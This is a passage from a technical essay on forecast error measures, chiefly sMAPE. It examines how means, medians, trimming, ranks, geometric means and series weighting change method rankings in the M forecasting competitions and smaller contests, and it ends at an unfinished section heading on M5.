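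Davydenko and Fildes (2016) say in *Forecast Error Measures* that sMAPE solves none of MAPE's problems, including extreme percentages. This is too harsh, at least for the version with separate absolute values in the denominator. Their criticism better fits the formula that Bauer and colleagues used, since that is Makridakis's 1993 version, which has no upper limit.

Even with the ceiling of 200, the mean and the median can be far apart. If the median of a set of scores is m, the mean can be anywhere from m/2 to 100 + m/2. The mean is lowest when half of the scores are 0 and the rest are m, and highest when half are m and the rest are 200. A method with a median of 10 could have a mean as low as 5 or as high as 105.

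The gap between mean and median is usually widest for methods that are normally accurate, because a score of 10 can rise by 190 points but fall by only 10. Suppose a method scores 10 on most series but fails on the rest, scoring 200. If it fails on 5 percent of series, its mean is 19.5, and the failures account for more than half of that. A second method that scores 15 on every series has the lower mean once the first fails on more than 2.6 percent of series, but the first keeps the lower median until it fails on half of them.

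If most scores are high, the mean can also be well below the median. In an extreme case, more than half of the actual values in a demand dataset are zero, and every method that never forecasts exactly zero has an sMdAPE of 200. The median then cannot rank these methods, but the mean still reflects their errors on the nonzero values.

The ceiling also affects the mean and the median differently when the analyst compares sMAPE with log errors. For positive data at a single horizon, each series supplies one sAPE. Since sAPE rises with the absolute log error, the median sAPE and the median absolute log error rank methods the same way if the number of series is odd, but the means may rank them differently. In the next table, one method is wrong by a factor of 2 on all three series, and another by factors of 1.1, 1.1 and 10.

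| Summary | Wrong by 2, 2 and 2 | Wrong by 1.1, 1.1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median sAPE | 66.67 | 9.52 |
| Median absolute log error | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Mean sAPE | 66.67 | 60.89 |
| Mean absolute log error | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The second method has the better median on both scales and the better mean sAPE, but the worse mean log error. The tenfold miss raises its mean sAPE relatively little because sAPE flattens out for large errors.

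The medians no longer always agree once each score is an average over several horizons. A series with errors by factors of 1.1 and 20 has an sMAPE of 95.24, better than the 100 for a series with two errors by a factor of 3, but its mean log error is worse, at 1.55 compared with 1.10. If such series fall in the middle of the distribution, the median sMAPE and the median of the series' mean log errors can rank methods differently.

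### What a median leaves out

Method A's median would still be 8 if it had scored 200 on both of its bad series. Davydenko and Fildes object that the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) reflects only changes in the lower half of the errors, so large errors don't affect it even when they are a regular part of a method's performance and not outliers. Armstrong and Collopy found medians of little use in developing rules for combining forecasts because the medians hardly changed when the rules did.

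Subgroup medians also do not determine the overall median. In this example, method C has the lower median on both the yearly and the monthly series, but the higher median across all six series.

| Series | Method C | Median of C | Method D | Median of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 18, 19, 20 | 19 | 5, 20, 21 | 20 |
| Monthly | 28, 29, 40 | 29 | 6, 30, 31 | 30 |
| All six | | 24 | | 20.5 |

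A method can have the lower median error in every category of series and still have the higher median error overall. This cannot happen with means if both methods forecast the same series, because the overall mean is the average of the category means, weighted by the number of series in each. Readers can therefore calculate the overall mean from the published category means and series counts, or leave out a category that is irrelevant to them. To do the same with medians, they need the score of every series.

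The difference between two medians need not equal the median of the paired differences. Suppose one method scores 10, 20 and 30 on three series, and another scores 8, 25 and 28 on the same three. The first method's median is lower by 5 points. But it is 2 points worse on the first and third series and 5 points better on the second, so the median of the paired differences favours the second method by 2 points. A statement that a method "improved the median by 5 points" could refer to either quantity. The difference between two means always equals the mean of the paired differences, so a statistical test of the mean paired difference also tests the difference between the published means.

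### Summarising within series first, or pooling everything

Two analysts can take medians of the same errors and still favor different methods if one reports the median sMAPE across series and the other reports the sMdAPE of all the individual forecasts. In the next example, method E is very accurate for the first two steps and inaccurate after that, while method F has moderate errors throughout.

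| Series | E's sAPE at horizons 1, 2, 3 | E's sMAPE | F's sAPE at horizons 1, 2, 3 | F's sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 50 | 19 | 9, 12, 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 60 | 23 | 10, 13, 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 90 | 34 | 11, 14, 20 | 15 |

F ranks first by median sMAPE (13, against 23 for E), but E ranks first by pooled sMdAPE (6, against 13 for F). E's failures at horizon 3 are only a third of its errors, too few to affect the pooled median, but they raise the average of every series. The median sMAPE limits the influence of bad series, while the pooled sMdAPE does the same for bad forecasts in any series. If errors grow with the horizon, as they usually do, the pooled median will tend to leave out the longest horizons.

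Hewamalage and colleagues note that an analyst can also summarise each horizon separately, then combine the horizons with or without weights. For the forecasts above, the medians across series at the three horizons are 3, 6 and 60 for E, and 10, 13 and 16 for F. These medians show that E goes wrong at the third horizon, which neither single number shows.

Summarizing errors within each series first or across series first gives the same result if the analyst uses the mean at both steps and every series has the same number of forecasts. If the numbers differ, pooling all the errors into one mean gives more weight to series with more forecasts. A monthly series with 18 test values would count three times as much as a yearly series with six.

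### Trimmed means and average ranks

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The analyst removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The median is the extreme case, which removes everything except the middle. Dropping the best and worst of the five scores in the first example gives trimmed means of 24.7 for A and 14.3 for B. B still wins because A's score of 60 remains. Winsorizing instead replaces each extreme score with its nearest remaining neighbour, which gives 28 for A and 14.8 for B.

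The amount of trimming can decide the result of a comparison. Davydenko and Fildes asked whether managers' adjustments made software forecasts more accurate. The table shows three summaries of the absolute percentage errors for the 4,779 forecasts that managers changed.

| Summary | Original forecast | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47.88 | 56.85 |
| Mean after a 2 percent trim | 34.51 | 37.22 |
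| Median | 24.98 | 19.98 |

The adjustments did harm when judged by the mean but helped when judged by the median. Trimming 2 percent removes most of the harm, and at some trim between 2 percent and the median the adjustments make no difference. Davydenko and Fildes add that trimming a skewed distribution biases the estimate of its mean, and that the bias depends on the number of observations as well as the share removed. Trimmed means from samples of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, even at the same trim percentage.

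Stephen Taylor, who studies financial markets, raised a more basic objection in one of several commentaries published with a reply by Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*. He wrote that finance researchers would consider it dubious to remove outliers, because dramatic changes in market prices really happen and have important consequences. Trimming is easier to defend when the extreme scores come from faulty data or from a denominator close to zero.

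Averaging ranks avoids having to choose how much to trim. The analyst ranks the methods on each series and averages each method's ranks, so the worst a method can do on any series is come last. In the first example, A ranks first on three series and second on two, so it averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6, however badly A fails on those two series.

A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are compared. Suppose a third method scores 15 on each of the first three series, 40 on the fourth and 50 on the fifth. It ranks last on the first three and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B moves ahead of A even though neither method's forecasts have changed. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* leaves out ranks partly for this reason, and partly because they don't show how large the errors are.

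Ranks are still useful for testing whether the differences between methods are larger than chance would produce. Bauer and colleagues applied the Friedman test, which compares average ranks, and rejected the hypothesis that all nine of their methods perform equally. That result does not establish which method is best, because the weakest methods alone could have led the test to reject equality. The two leading methods had similar mean sMAPEs of 19.46 and 19.95.

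Percent Better counts how often a method beats a single baseline, so the result does not depend on the other competitors. Davydenko and Fildes point out that when a method and the baseline often make identical forecasts, as can happen with slow-moving products, the method can beat the baseline in fewer than half of the cases without being worse than it.

### Geometric means of error ratios

Comparing the methods on each series before summarising also keeps difficult series from dominating. Dividing A's sMAPE by B's gives the error ratios 0.5, 0.55, 0.67, 3 and 3.6. Their arithmetic mean is 1.66, which suggests that A's errors are 66 percent larger than B's. But dividing B's scores by A's gives a mean ratio of 1.19, which suggests the contradictory conclusion that B's errors are 19 percent larger than A's. The arithmetic mean is biased in favour of whichever method is in the denominator, because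 a ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

The geometric mean multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root. It is 1.14 for A divided by B and 0.87, or 1/1.14, for B divided by A, so the conclusion is the same in both directions. Halving the error on one series also exactly offsets doubling it on another. Davydenko and Fildes criticise MASE for lacking this property. They show that MASE is a weighted arithmetic mean of error ratios, with the naive forecast as the baseline. A method that halves the baseline's error on one series and doubles it on another gets an average of 1.25, so the baseline appears better.

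The geometric mean fails when an error is close to zero. If A's score on the first series were 0.01 instead of 5, its mean sMAPE would fall only from 33.8 to 32.8, but the first error ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.001 and the geometric mean from 1.14 to 0.33. One nearly perfect series would make A appear to have a third of B's error, despite A's scores of 60 and 90 on other series. If A's score were exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other scores were. If B's score were zero instead, the ratio would be infinite. The sMAPE ceiling of 200 doesn't prevent this, because it limits large scores, not those near zero.

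Armstrong and Collopy limited the effect of extreme ratios by replacing those below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 10 with 10. In the example, this gives a geometric mean of 0.52, so A still ranks first. Five series are clearly too few to offset one extreme ratio. With 100 series, a single ratio of 0.01 would multiply the geometric mean by about 0.95.

Combining the errors over several horizons before dividing also helps, because a method is unlikely to be almost perfect at all of them. In Armstrong and Collopy's data, 2.1 percent of the ratios for annual forecasts one year ahead were outside the limits of 0.01 and 10, compared with 0.3 percent when they summed the errors over six years. For quarterly data, the share fell from 4.1 percent for one quarter ahead to 0.7 percent for the whole horizon.

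Even when no error is close to zero, a geometric mean treats equal percentage improvements as equally valuable, so cutting an error from 2 to 1 counts as much as cutting one from 80 to 40. This makes sense for judging which method extracts more information from each series, but it may have little to do with the costs of forecast errors. Armstrong and Collopy themselves considered such relative measures unsuitable for most management decisions.

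### The recommendations of 1992 and 2013

Armstrong and Collopy tested how stable the rankings of forecasting methods were under six measures. They divided series from the M-Competition into small subsamples and ranked up to 13 methods on each. If a measure is reliable, a method that does well on one subsample should do well on the others. The table gives the average rank correlation between subsamples, where 1 means an identical order. The last column shows how many annual series each measure would need, for forecasts one year ahead, to be as reliable as Percent Better is with 18 series. "Relative" errors are divided by the naive forecast's error.

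| Measure | Average rank correlation | Series needed |
|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 |
| Median relative absolute error | 0.58 | 19 |
| Geometric mean relative absolute error | 0.53 | 18 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 55 |
| Root mean square error | 0.20 | 170 |

To their surprise, MdAPE was no more reliable than MAPE on average, but the results varied widely. For annual forecasts six years ahead, MdAPE had a correlation of 0.79 and MAPE only 0.30, but for quarterly forecasts one quarter ahead, MdAPE had 0.14 and MAPE 0.59. They did not test sMAPE. Since sMAPE has fewer extreme values than MAPE, replacing its mean with a median should improve stability even less.

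Armstrong and Collopy recommended choosing between methods with the median relative absolute error when there are few series and with MdAPE when there are many. They argued that reliability matters less in a large collection, while MdAPE resists outliers and relates more closely to decisions than relative errors do. They rejected Percent Better despite its reliability because it ignores the size of errors. The choice of measure also mattered less with more series. The average correlation between the rankings from different measures rose from 0.34 with 18 annual series to 0.68 with all 90.

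Robert Fildes, writing in the same journal in 1992, also favoured relative errors and a geometric mean. As Davydenko and Fildes describe the procedure, the analyst forecasts each series from several origins and multiplies together the squared errors of the method. The analyst then divides by the same product for a benchmark and takes the root that turns the result back into an average ratio. The last step is to take the geometric mean of these ratios across series. For a series with n forecasts, where e is the method's error and b is the benchmark's, the ratio is

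(product of e² / product of b²)^(1/(2n)) = (product of |e/b|)^(1/n)

The squares and the square root cancel, so this is the geometric mean of the relative absolute errors. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the same basic measure for calibrating a model. In his commentary, Chatfield praised it for being independent of scale and little affected by outliers. He also agreed with Fildes that a comparison should not depend on a single forecast origin.

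Fildes's data came from one telephone company, and according to Chatfield all of the series trended downward. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* later compared the two collections and confirmed that the telecommunications series were more alike than those in the M-Competition. The difference matters for the choice of summary. Fildes found that the logarithms of his ratios were roughly normally distributed, so their average describes a typical series well. Patrick Thompson, another commentator, wrote that in his experience this was not true of the M-Competition data.

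Davydenko and Fildes found a further problem with taking geometric means of individual errors. They simulated two methods whose errors have the same variance. The first method's errors follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the second's are normally distributed. The methods are equally good by squared error, and the ratio of their expected absolute errors is about 0.80 in favour of the first, but the geometric mean of the relative errors is 0.69. The geometric mean therefore exaggerates the advantage of a method whose forecasts are often very close and occasionally far off.

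Their solution is to use an ordinary mean within each series, so that large misses count in full, and a geometric mean only across series:

average relative MAE = exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the method's mean absolute error on series i divided by the baseline's, and nᵢ is the number of forecasts for that series. A value below 1 means the method improves on the baseline. By this measure, the managers' adjustments reduced the error by 10 percent on average. Downward adjustments reduced it by 29 percent and upward ones by only 4 percent. For the upward adjustments, the trimmed MAPE rose from 30.98 to 40.56, while the MdAPE fell from 25.48 to 20.65.

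Trimming the logarithms of the ratios causes less bias than trimming percentage errors, because the logarithms have a nearly symmetric distribution. Davydenko and Fildes suggest removing 5 percent at each end, which changed the overall result only from 0.90 to 0.89. The measure still requires a positive error for both methods and more than about four forecasts on every series. With only one forecast per series, it becomes the geometric mean of individual errors.

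An analyst can replace the mean absolute error in this formula with sMAPE. sMAPE is already unit-free, so the division instead adjusts for how hard each series is to forecast. Some recent benchmarks report one minus the geometric mean as a skill score.

Davydenko and Fildes chose their measure on the assumption that the loss from an error is proportional to its size. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy argued in their 1992 commentary that no single measure can capture everything about a method, and that analysts should look at several, along with the full distribution of forecasts and outcomes. Armstrong and Collopy replied that people who can choose among many measures tend to pick those that confirm what they already believe, and that this had happened in the debate over the M-Competition. They advised justifying the choice in advance. The two positions are compatible if the analyst names one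 summary for the ranking before seeing any results and then publishes the scores of every series, so that others can calculate other summaries.

### Weighting series or categories

A mean across series gives each series the same weight, so the most common type of series has the most influence. Suppose a collection has 80 monthly and 20 yearly series, and two methods have the following mean sMAPEs.

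| Average | Method G | Method H |
|---|---|---|
| 80 monthly series | 12 | 14 |
| 20 yearly series | 20 | 15 |
| Each series weighted equally | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Each category weighted equally | 16.0 | 14.5 |

G ranks first if every series has equal weight, but H ranks first if the two categories have equal weight. G is 2 points better on monthly series and 5 points worse on yearly ones, so it ranks first whenever the monthly series have more than 5/7 (about 71 percent) of the weight. Pooling individual forecasts would favour G even more, because each monthly series has 18 forecasts and each yearly one has six. The monthly series would then have 92 percent of the weight, and the averages would be 12.6 for G and 14.1 for H.

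Weighting every series equally makes sense if the user's own data have the same mix as the collection. A user who wants a method that works for both types, and who thinks the 80–20 split only reflects which series were available, may prefer to give each category equal weight. But grouping the same series by industry instead of frequency could change the ranking.

The average relative MAE is a geometric mean that weights each series by its number of forecasts, and this weighting can change whether a method beats the baseline. If a method's MAE is 0.8 times the baseline's on a series with 10 forecasts and 1.1 times the baseline's on a series with 30, the weighted result is 1.02, slightly worse than the baseline. With equal weights it is 0.94, an improvement of 6 percent.

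Organisers rarely draw their series at random from a known population, so statistical theory does not settle which weights are right. Thompson argued that conclusions from a collection not drawn this way apply only to the series in it. Armstrong and Collopy disagreed, and reported that their M-Competition conclusions about forecasting methods also held on four other data sets. Users can partly avoid the dispute by reweighting the published category means to match their own data, if the organisers reported means and not only medians.

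## What the forecasting competitions show

In a forecasting competition, every entrant predicts the same test values, and the organisers usually report several error measures, so anyone can check whether a different measure would have changed the winner. Spyros Makridakis has run the best-known contests, the M competitions, since 1982. The first had no clear winner, because different methods led on different measures. In M4, one entry came first by both sMAPE and MASE, but the order of the entries behind it differed between the two measures.

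The table gives the number of series at each frequency, followed by the longest horizon in steps.

| Competition | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 181 (6) | 203 (8) | 617 (18) | none |
| M3 (2000) | 645 (6) | 756 (8) | 1,428 (18) | 174 (8) |
| M4 (2018) | 23,000 (6) | 24,000 (8) | 48,000 (18) | 5,000 weekly (13), daily (14) and hourly (48) |
| M5 (2020) | none | none | none | 42,840 daily (28) |

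### The first M competition

The first competition predates the name sMAPE. In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) compared 24 methods by MAPE, mean squared error, median absolute percentage error, average rank and the percentage of times one method beat another. They tested three of the methods on only every ninth series, 111 in all. One of the three was Box-Jenkins, which took an expert more than an hour per series.

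The organisers left out a few series with a MAPE above 1,000 percent, so the averages for different methods do not always cover the same series. Using sMAPE would have made these exclusions unnecessary, because it cannot exceed 200 percent.

Armstrong and Lusk's *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (1983) contains responses from seven outside experts. One expert, Everette Gardner, described several methods whose ranking depended on the error measure. The organisers had recommended "Combining A", a simple average of six methods, and it beat all six by MAPE and by average rank. But two of the six, Holt and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, did about as well on median error and better on squared error. Bayesian forecasting had the lowest squared error but was mediocre on the other measures. On the 111 series, Lewandowski's method had the lowest median error.

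Chatfield found that five series determined the ranking on squared error, so the reversals on that measure are weak evidence. Makridakis and colleagues noticed the instability themselves. The Automatic AEP method had one of the best squared errors on the 1,001 series and one of the worst on the 111, while its results on the other four measures were more consistent. The contrast between MAPE and the median is more informative. If Combining A and Holt have similar medians but Combining A has the lower mean, averaging the six methods helped mainly on series with large percentage errors.

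### M3 under three measures

M3 was the first M competition to rely on sMAPE. The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page lists it with four other measures: the median symmetric percentage error, the median relative absolute error, average rank and percentage better. Theta, a simple method that amounts to exponential smoothing with a trend, won by sMAPE. Rob Hyndman later rescored the submitted forecasts from Theta and six commercial software entries.

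| Entry | Recalculated sMAPE | MASE | MAPE | Published sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 1.39 | 17.42 | 13.01 |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 | 1.47 | 18.00 | 13.19 |
| ForecastX | 13.09 | 1.42 | 17.35 | 13.49 |
| B–J automatic | 13.72 | 1.54 | 19.13 | 14.01 |
| AutoBox2 | 13.82 | 1.51 | 18.23 | 14.41 |
| AutoBox1 | 15.20 | 1.69 | 20.36 | 15.23 |
| AutoBox3 | 15.46 | 1.57 | 19.31 | 15.33 |

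Theta ranks first by sMAPE and MASE, but ForecastX narrowly beats it by MAPE. Ranking by MASE instead of sMAPE swaps each successive pair of methods below Theta, putting ForecastX ahead of ForecastPro, AutoBox2 ahead of B–J automatic, and AutoBox3 ahead of AutoBox1. The last reversal is sizeable, since AutoBox1's sMAPE is 2 percent lower than AutoBox3's but its MASE is 8 percent higher.

sMAPE and MASE disagree because they give more weight to different series. For example, one series has a level of 1,000 and usually moves by 5 per step. If the actual value is 1,000 and the forecast is 1,020, the sAPE is 1.98 and the scaled error is 4. Another series has a level of 100 and usually moves by 40 per step. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 140, the sAPE is 33.33 and the scaled error is 1. Volatile series therefore count heavily in a mean sMAPE, and smooth series with strong trends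 count heavily in a mean MASE.

Hyndman and Koehler used the M3 data to demonstrate MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, where they advised against every measure that the organisers of M1 and M3 had used. One of their examples, M3 series N0472, has consecutive observations with the same value. The naive forecast's error there is zero, so dividing another method's error by it gives an infinite value, or an undefined one if that error is also zero. A median can stay finite despite a few infinite values, but the analyst has to decide what to do with the undefined ones.

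### Why the published M3 scores are hard to reproduce

Hyndman could not match the published sMAPE values with any version of the formula. Most of the discrepancy for Theta seems to come from how the series were weighted. He averaged the errors within each series and then across series, so every series counted equally. Pooling all 37,014 forecasts gives more weight to monthly series, which make up 48 percent of the series but 69 percent of the forecasts.

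Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, recomputed the M3 scores with separate absolute values in the denominator and published them by frequency. Theta scores 16.97 for yearly series, 8.96 for quarterly, 13.89 for monthly and 4.41 for the other series. Readers can combine these scores using either set of weights.

| Entry | Weighted by series | Weighted by forecasts | Published in 2000 |
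|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 13.05 | 13.01 |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 | 13.24 | 13.19 |
| B–J automatic | 13.72 | 14.00 | 14.01 |

The first column matches Hyndman's recalculated figures to two decimal places, and the second is within 0.05 of the published ones. Rounding or the treatment of negative forecasts could account for the remaining differences. Weighting may not explain every entry, because the gaps for ForecastX (0.40) and AutoBox2 (0.59) are wider than the 0.18 to 0.29 that weighting produces for these three methods.

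The weighting can also change a ranking, even when the forecasts and the sMAPE formula stay the same. Makridakis and colleagues included an ensemble of simple feed-forward neural networks, which scores 13.37 when weighted by forecasts, behind ForecastPro. When weighted by series, it scores 12.95 and moves ahead, because it did better than ForecastPro on yearly and quarterly series and worse on monthly ones.

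### A curve of error by horizon changes its series

Competition reports often plot the average error at each horizon. In M3, all 3,003 series contribute up to horizon 6. The yearly series then drop out, leaving 2,358, and after horizon 8 only the 1,428 monthly series remain. The table shows how this affects the average errors of Theta and ETS, a program that automatically selects an exponential smoothing model. The last column gives ETS's scores on a fixed set of 1,045 long monthly series.

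| Horizon | Series in M3 average | Theta | ETS | ETS on 1,045 monthly series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,003 | 8.40 | 8.54 | 8.24 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 13.92 | 14.20 | 9.80 |
| 8 | 2,358 | 11.98 | 12.62 | 10.06 |
| 12 | 1,428 | 13.23 | 13.45 | 10.92 |
| 18 | 1,428 | 18.36 | 19.20 | 15.63 |

Theta's average error falls by almost 2 points between horizons 6 and 8. Of the 14 methods for which Makridakis and colleagues report M3 scores by horizon, 13 have a lower average error at horizon 8 than at horizon 6. On the fixed set of 1,045 monthly series, all 11 methods have a higher average error at horizon 8, as expected for forecasts further ahead.

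The yearly series have this much influence because a horizon of 6 means six years for them but six months for a monthly series. If Theta's error on the non-yearly series did not fall between horizons 6 and 8, its average error on the yearly series at horizon 6 must have been at least 21. That is plausible, given that its error on the yearly series averaged 16.97 over all six years. After horizon 8, the quarterly and "other" series, which have low errors, drop out, so part of the rise in average error between horizons 8 and 12 comes from their absence.

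Comparing two methods at the same horizon is still fair, because both forecast the same series, but comparing different horizons is a problem. Hyndman and Koehler's MASE curves average over all the M3 series available at each horizon, so the mix of series changes at the same two points. M1 has this problem too, since it used the same horizons. Its organisers found that Lewandowski's method did best from horizon 7 onwards, but this finding applies only to quarterly and monthly series. Drawing a separate curve for each frequency avoids the problem.

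The changing mix can also distort the gap between two methods. Makridakis and colleagues compared a large neural-network ensemble with a combination of two statistical methods. Across all of M3, the two are level at horizon 1, and the neural networks are 10.3 percent better at horizon 18. On the fixed monthly set, the neural networks are 8.1 percent worse at horizon 1 and 8.4 percent better at horizon 18. They therefore do improve relative to the statistical combination as the horizon lengthens, but the curve for all series doesn't show that they are less accurate one month ahead on the monthly set.

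### Later methods on the M3 series

The M3 ranking is now mainly of historical interest. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) still found the older statistical methods more accurate on the 1,045 monthly M3 series. One step ahead, the only statistical method that the best of ten machine-learning methods beat was Naive 2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. Each machine-learning model was trained on a single series. The 2022 study trained neural networks on many series at once and combined 200 of them, and this ensemble came first by both sMAPE and MASE.

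| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 200 neural networks | 10.41 | 0.86 |
| Median of ARIMA and ETS | 10.97 | 0.88 |
| ETS | 11.17 | 0.90 |
| DeepAR | 11.25 | 0.93 |
| Transformer | 11.36 | 0.96 |
| WaveNet | 11.51 | 0.97 |
| ARIMA | 11.98 | 0.91 |
| Naive 2 | 12.71 | 1.05 |

DeepAR, Transformer and WaveNet are three of the four types of neural network in the ensemble, and ARIMA is a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. All three networks beat ARIMA on sMAPE but lose to it on MASE. The two measures disagree more sharply for forecasts 13 to 18 months ahead, where ARIMA's sMAPE of 15.36 is worse than the Naive 2 benchmark's 15.01, but its MASE of 1.21 is 10 percent better than Naive 2's 1.35.

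Across all 3,003 series, the ensemble scored 12.27, N-BEATS (another neural-network method) 12.37, and Theta 13.05. M3's test values had been public for two decades by then, so researchers could have tuned their methods to them, even unintentionally. The 2022 study reduced this risk by using the last part of each training history to choose settings. It also repeated the comparison over two forecast origins, where the ensemble still led, scoring 12.60 against 13.50 for the statistical combination. For the 1,045 monthly series, the ensemble took about two weeks of computing time to train and forecast, compared with 78 minutes for the combination.

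### Differences between domains

In M1, the most accurate method depended heavily on where the data came from. Lewandowski's method had a MAPE of 13.7 percent on microeconomic series, such as the sales of one firm, and 18.2 percent on macroeconomic series. Parzen's method had a MAPE of 18.4 percent on the micro series and 11.2 percent on the macro series. Makridakis and colleagues called these differences significant, but they come from only 33 micro and 35 macro series. A single series on which Parzen's MAPE was 155 percentage points higher than Lewandowski's would produce the whole gap on the micro series. For demographic and industry-wide series, the organisers found that the choice of method made little difference.

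An average for a whole domain can also mislead because domains contain different mixes of frequencies. The table uses the International Institute of Forecasters' counts for M3. The last column gives the sMAPE that Theta would get in each domain if only frequency affected its errors. These values are calculated, not results from the competition.

| Domain | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | Theta's sMAPE from frequency alone |
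|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 245 | 57 | 111 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Industry | 102 | 83 | 334 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Micro | 146 | 204 | 474 | 4 | 13.2 |
| Finance | 58 | 76 | 145 | 29 | 12.4 |
| Macro | 83 | 336 | 312 | 0 | 12.0 |

Demographic series would look 2.6 points harder to forecast than financial ones even if domain made no difference, because more than half of the demographic series are yearly. To find out whether they really are harder, an analyst has to compare the two domains within one frequency and at the same horizons.

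### M4 and the overall weighted average

For M4, the organisers combined sMAPE and MASE into one score, the overall weighted average (OWA). They divided a method's mean sMAPE and mean MASE across all series by those of Naive 2 and averaged the two ratios:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2)

Naive 2 scores 1 by definition, and lower is better. The table shows the four entries with the lowest OWA, under their developers' names.

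| Entry | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 11.374 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 11.720 | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 11.845 | 1.547 | 0.841 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 11.695 | 1.571 | 0.842 |
| Naive 2 | 13.564 | 1.912 | 1.000 |

Slawek Smyl's entry, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, ranked first on every measure. The order of the other three depends on the measure. Jaganathan and Prakash are second by sMAPE and last of the four by MASE, while Pawlikowski and colleagues are second by MASE and last by sMAPE. The two entries have almost the same OWA. The benchmark's scores determine how OWA weighs the two measures against each other. With these values, reducing MASE by 0.14 offsets one extra point of sMAPE.

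The organisers gave each series equal weight, so readers can rebuild the winner's sMAPE from its scores by frequency.

| Frequency | Share of series | Smyl's sMAPE | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23% | 13.176 | 3.03 |
| Quarterly | 24% | 9.679 | 2.32 |
| Monthly | 48% | 12.126 | 5.82 |
| Weekly, daily and hourly | 5% | 4.014 | 0.20 |
| All | 100% | | 11.37 |

Monthly series make up just over half of the total, enough to put Jaganathan and Prakash ahead of Montero-Manso and colleagues for second place by sMAPE. Montero-Manso and colleagues had lower errors on yearly series (13.528 against 13.712) and quarterly series (9.733 against 9.809), but higher errors on monthly series (12.639 against 12.487). If the three main frequencies had equal weight, Montero-Manso and colleagues would have the lower average, 11.97 against 12.00.

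Yearly series supply 45 percent of Smyl's mean MASE, and monthly series supply 28 percent. His MASE was 2.980 on yearly series and 0.884 on monthly ones, partly because M4's version divides by the error of using the value from one year earlier as the forecast. For yearly data, that is a one-step forecast, while the forecasts being scored go up to six steps ahead. OWA therefore gives equal weight to sMAPE, in which monthly series count most, and MASE, in which yearly series do.

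The organisers also prepared the data in a way that suits sMAPE. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) reports that they excluded low-volume series and those with many zeros. If a remaining series had values below 10, they added a constant to raise its minimum to 10. This avoids division by numbers near zero, but it changes the scores. With an actual value of 2 and a forecast of 4, the sAPE is 66.67. Adding 8 to both gives 10 and 12, and the sAPE drops to 18.18. MASE stays the same, because a constant cancels out of every difference. M4's results are therefore a poor guide to how sMAPE behaves on small numbers.

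Häußer also reports means and medians for 1,320 configurations of one type of neural network on 2,400 monthly M4 series with at most 20 years of history. Among the 30 configurations with the lowest mean MASE, the one with the lowest mean sMAPE (17.590) has the highest median sMAPE (12.791), and the one with the highest mean (17.903) has the lowest median (12.254). The differences are only 2 to 4 percent, but which of these two configurations looks better depends on whether one compares means or medians.

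In another test, Häußer reran the best monthly configuration with 30 random starting points. One run had the worst mean MASE, 0.907, because of a single series with a MASE of 60.4. Without that series, the mean would have been about 0.88, in line with the other runs. The run's mean sMAPE was among the lowest, and the poor forecast for that series could add at most 0.08 points to it.

In M4, none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the organisers' simple combination of statistical methods, and only one beat Naive 2. But within a few years, neural networks trained on many series at once outperformed the statistical methods on M3. Smyl's method still had the best overall accuracy in Häußer's 2026 comparison, although that study did not include the newer models pretrained on large collections of series.

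### CIF 2016, NN5 and Web Traffic

Smaller contests also used sMAPE, and a single series affects their mean scores much more. CIF 2016 had 72 monthly series, most of them artificial. NN5 had 111 series of daily cash machine withdrawals, with a horizon of 56 days. If a method's score on one series rises from 10 to 200, its mean sMAPE rises by 2.6 points in CIF 2016 and 1.7 points in NN5, but by only 0.002 in M4. Researchers using these two collections often report the mean, median and average rank together, which is sensible with so few series. CIF 2016 also has M3's problem with horizons, because 15 of its series end at horizon 6 and the other 57 continue to 12.

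Kaggle's 2017 Web Traffic contest covered daily views of about 145,000 Wikipedia pages, so no single page could affect the overall score much. The difficulty was that many pages had few or no visitors on a typical day. Kaggle counted a correct forecast of zero as an error of 0.

The winner, Artur Suilin, considered sMAPE unsuitable for training a neural network directly because it jumps when the actual value is zero. He described two smoother substitutes: a version of the formula with a minimum denominator, which later studies adopted, and the absolute error of log(1 + views). He also rounded his forecasts to whole numbers, which is the right choice under sMAPE when the data are counts. His solution is an example of fitting forecasts to the measure, and someone planning server capacity for the same pages would have needed different forecasts.

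### Why M5 dropped sMAPE

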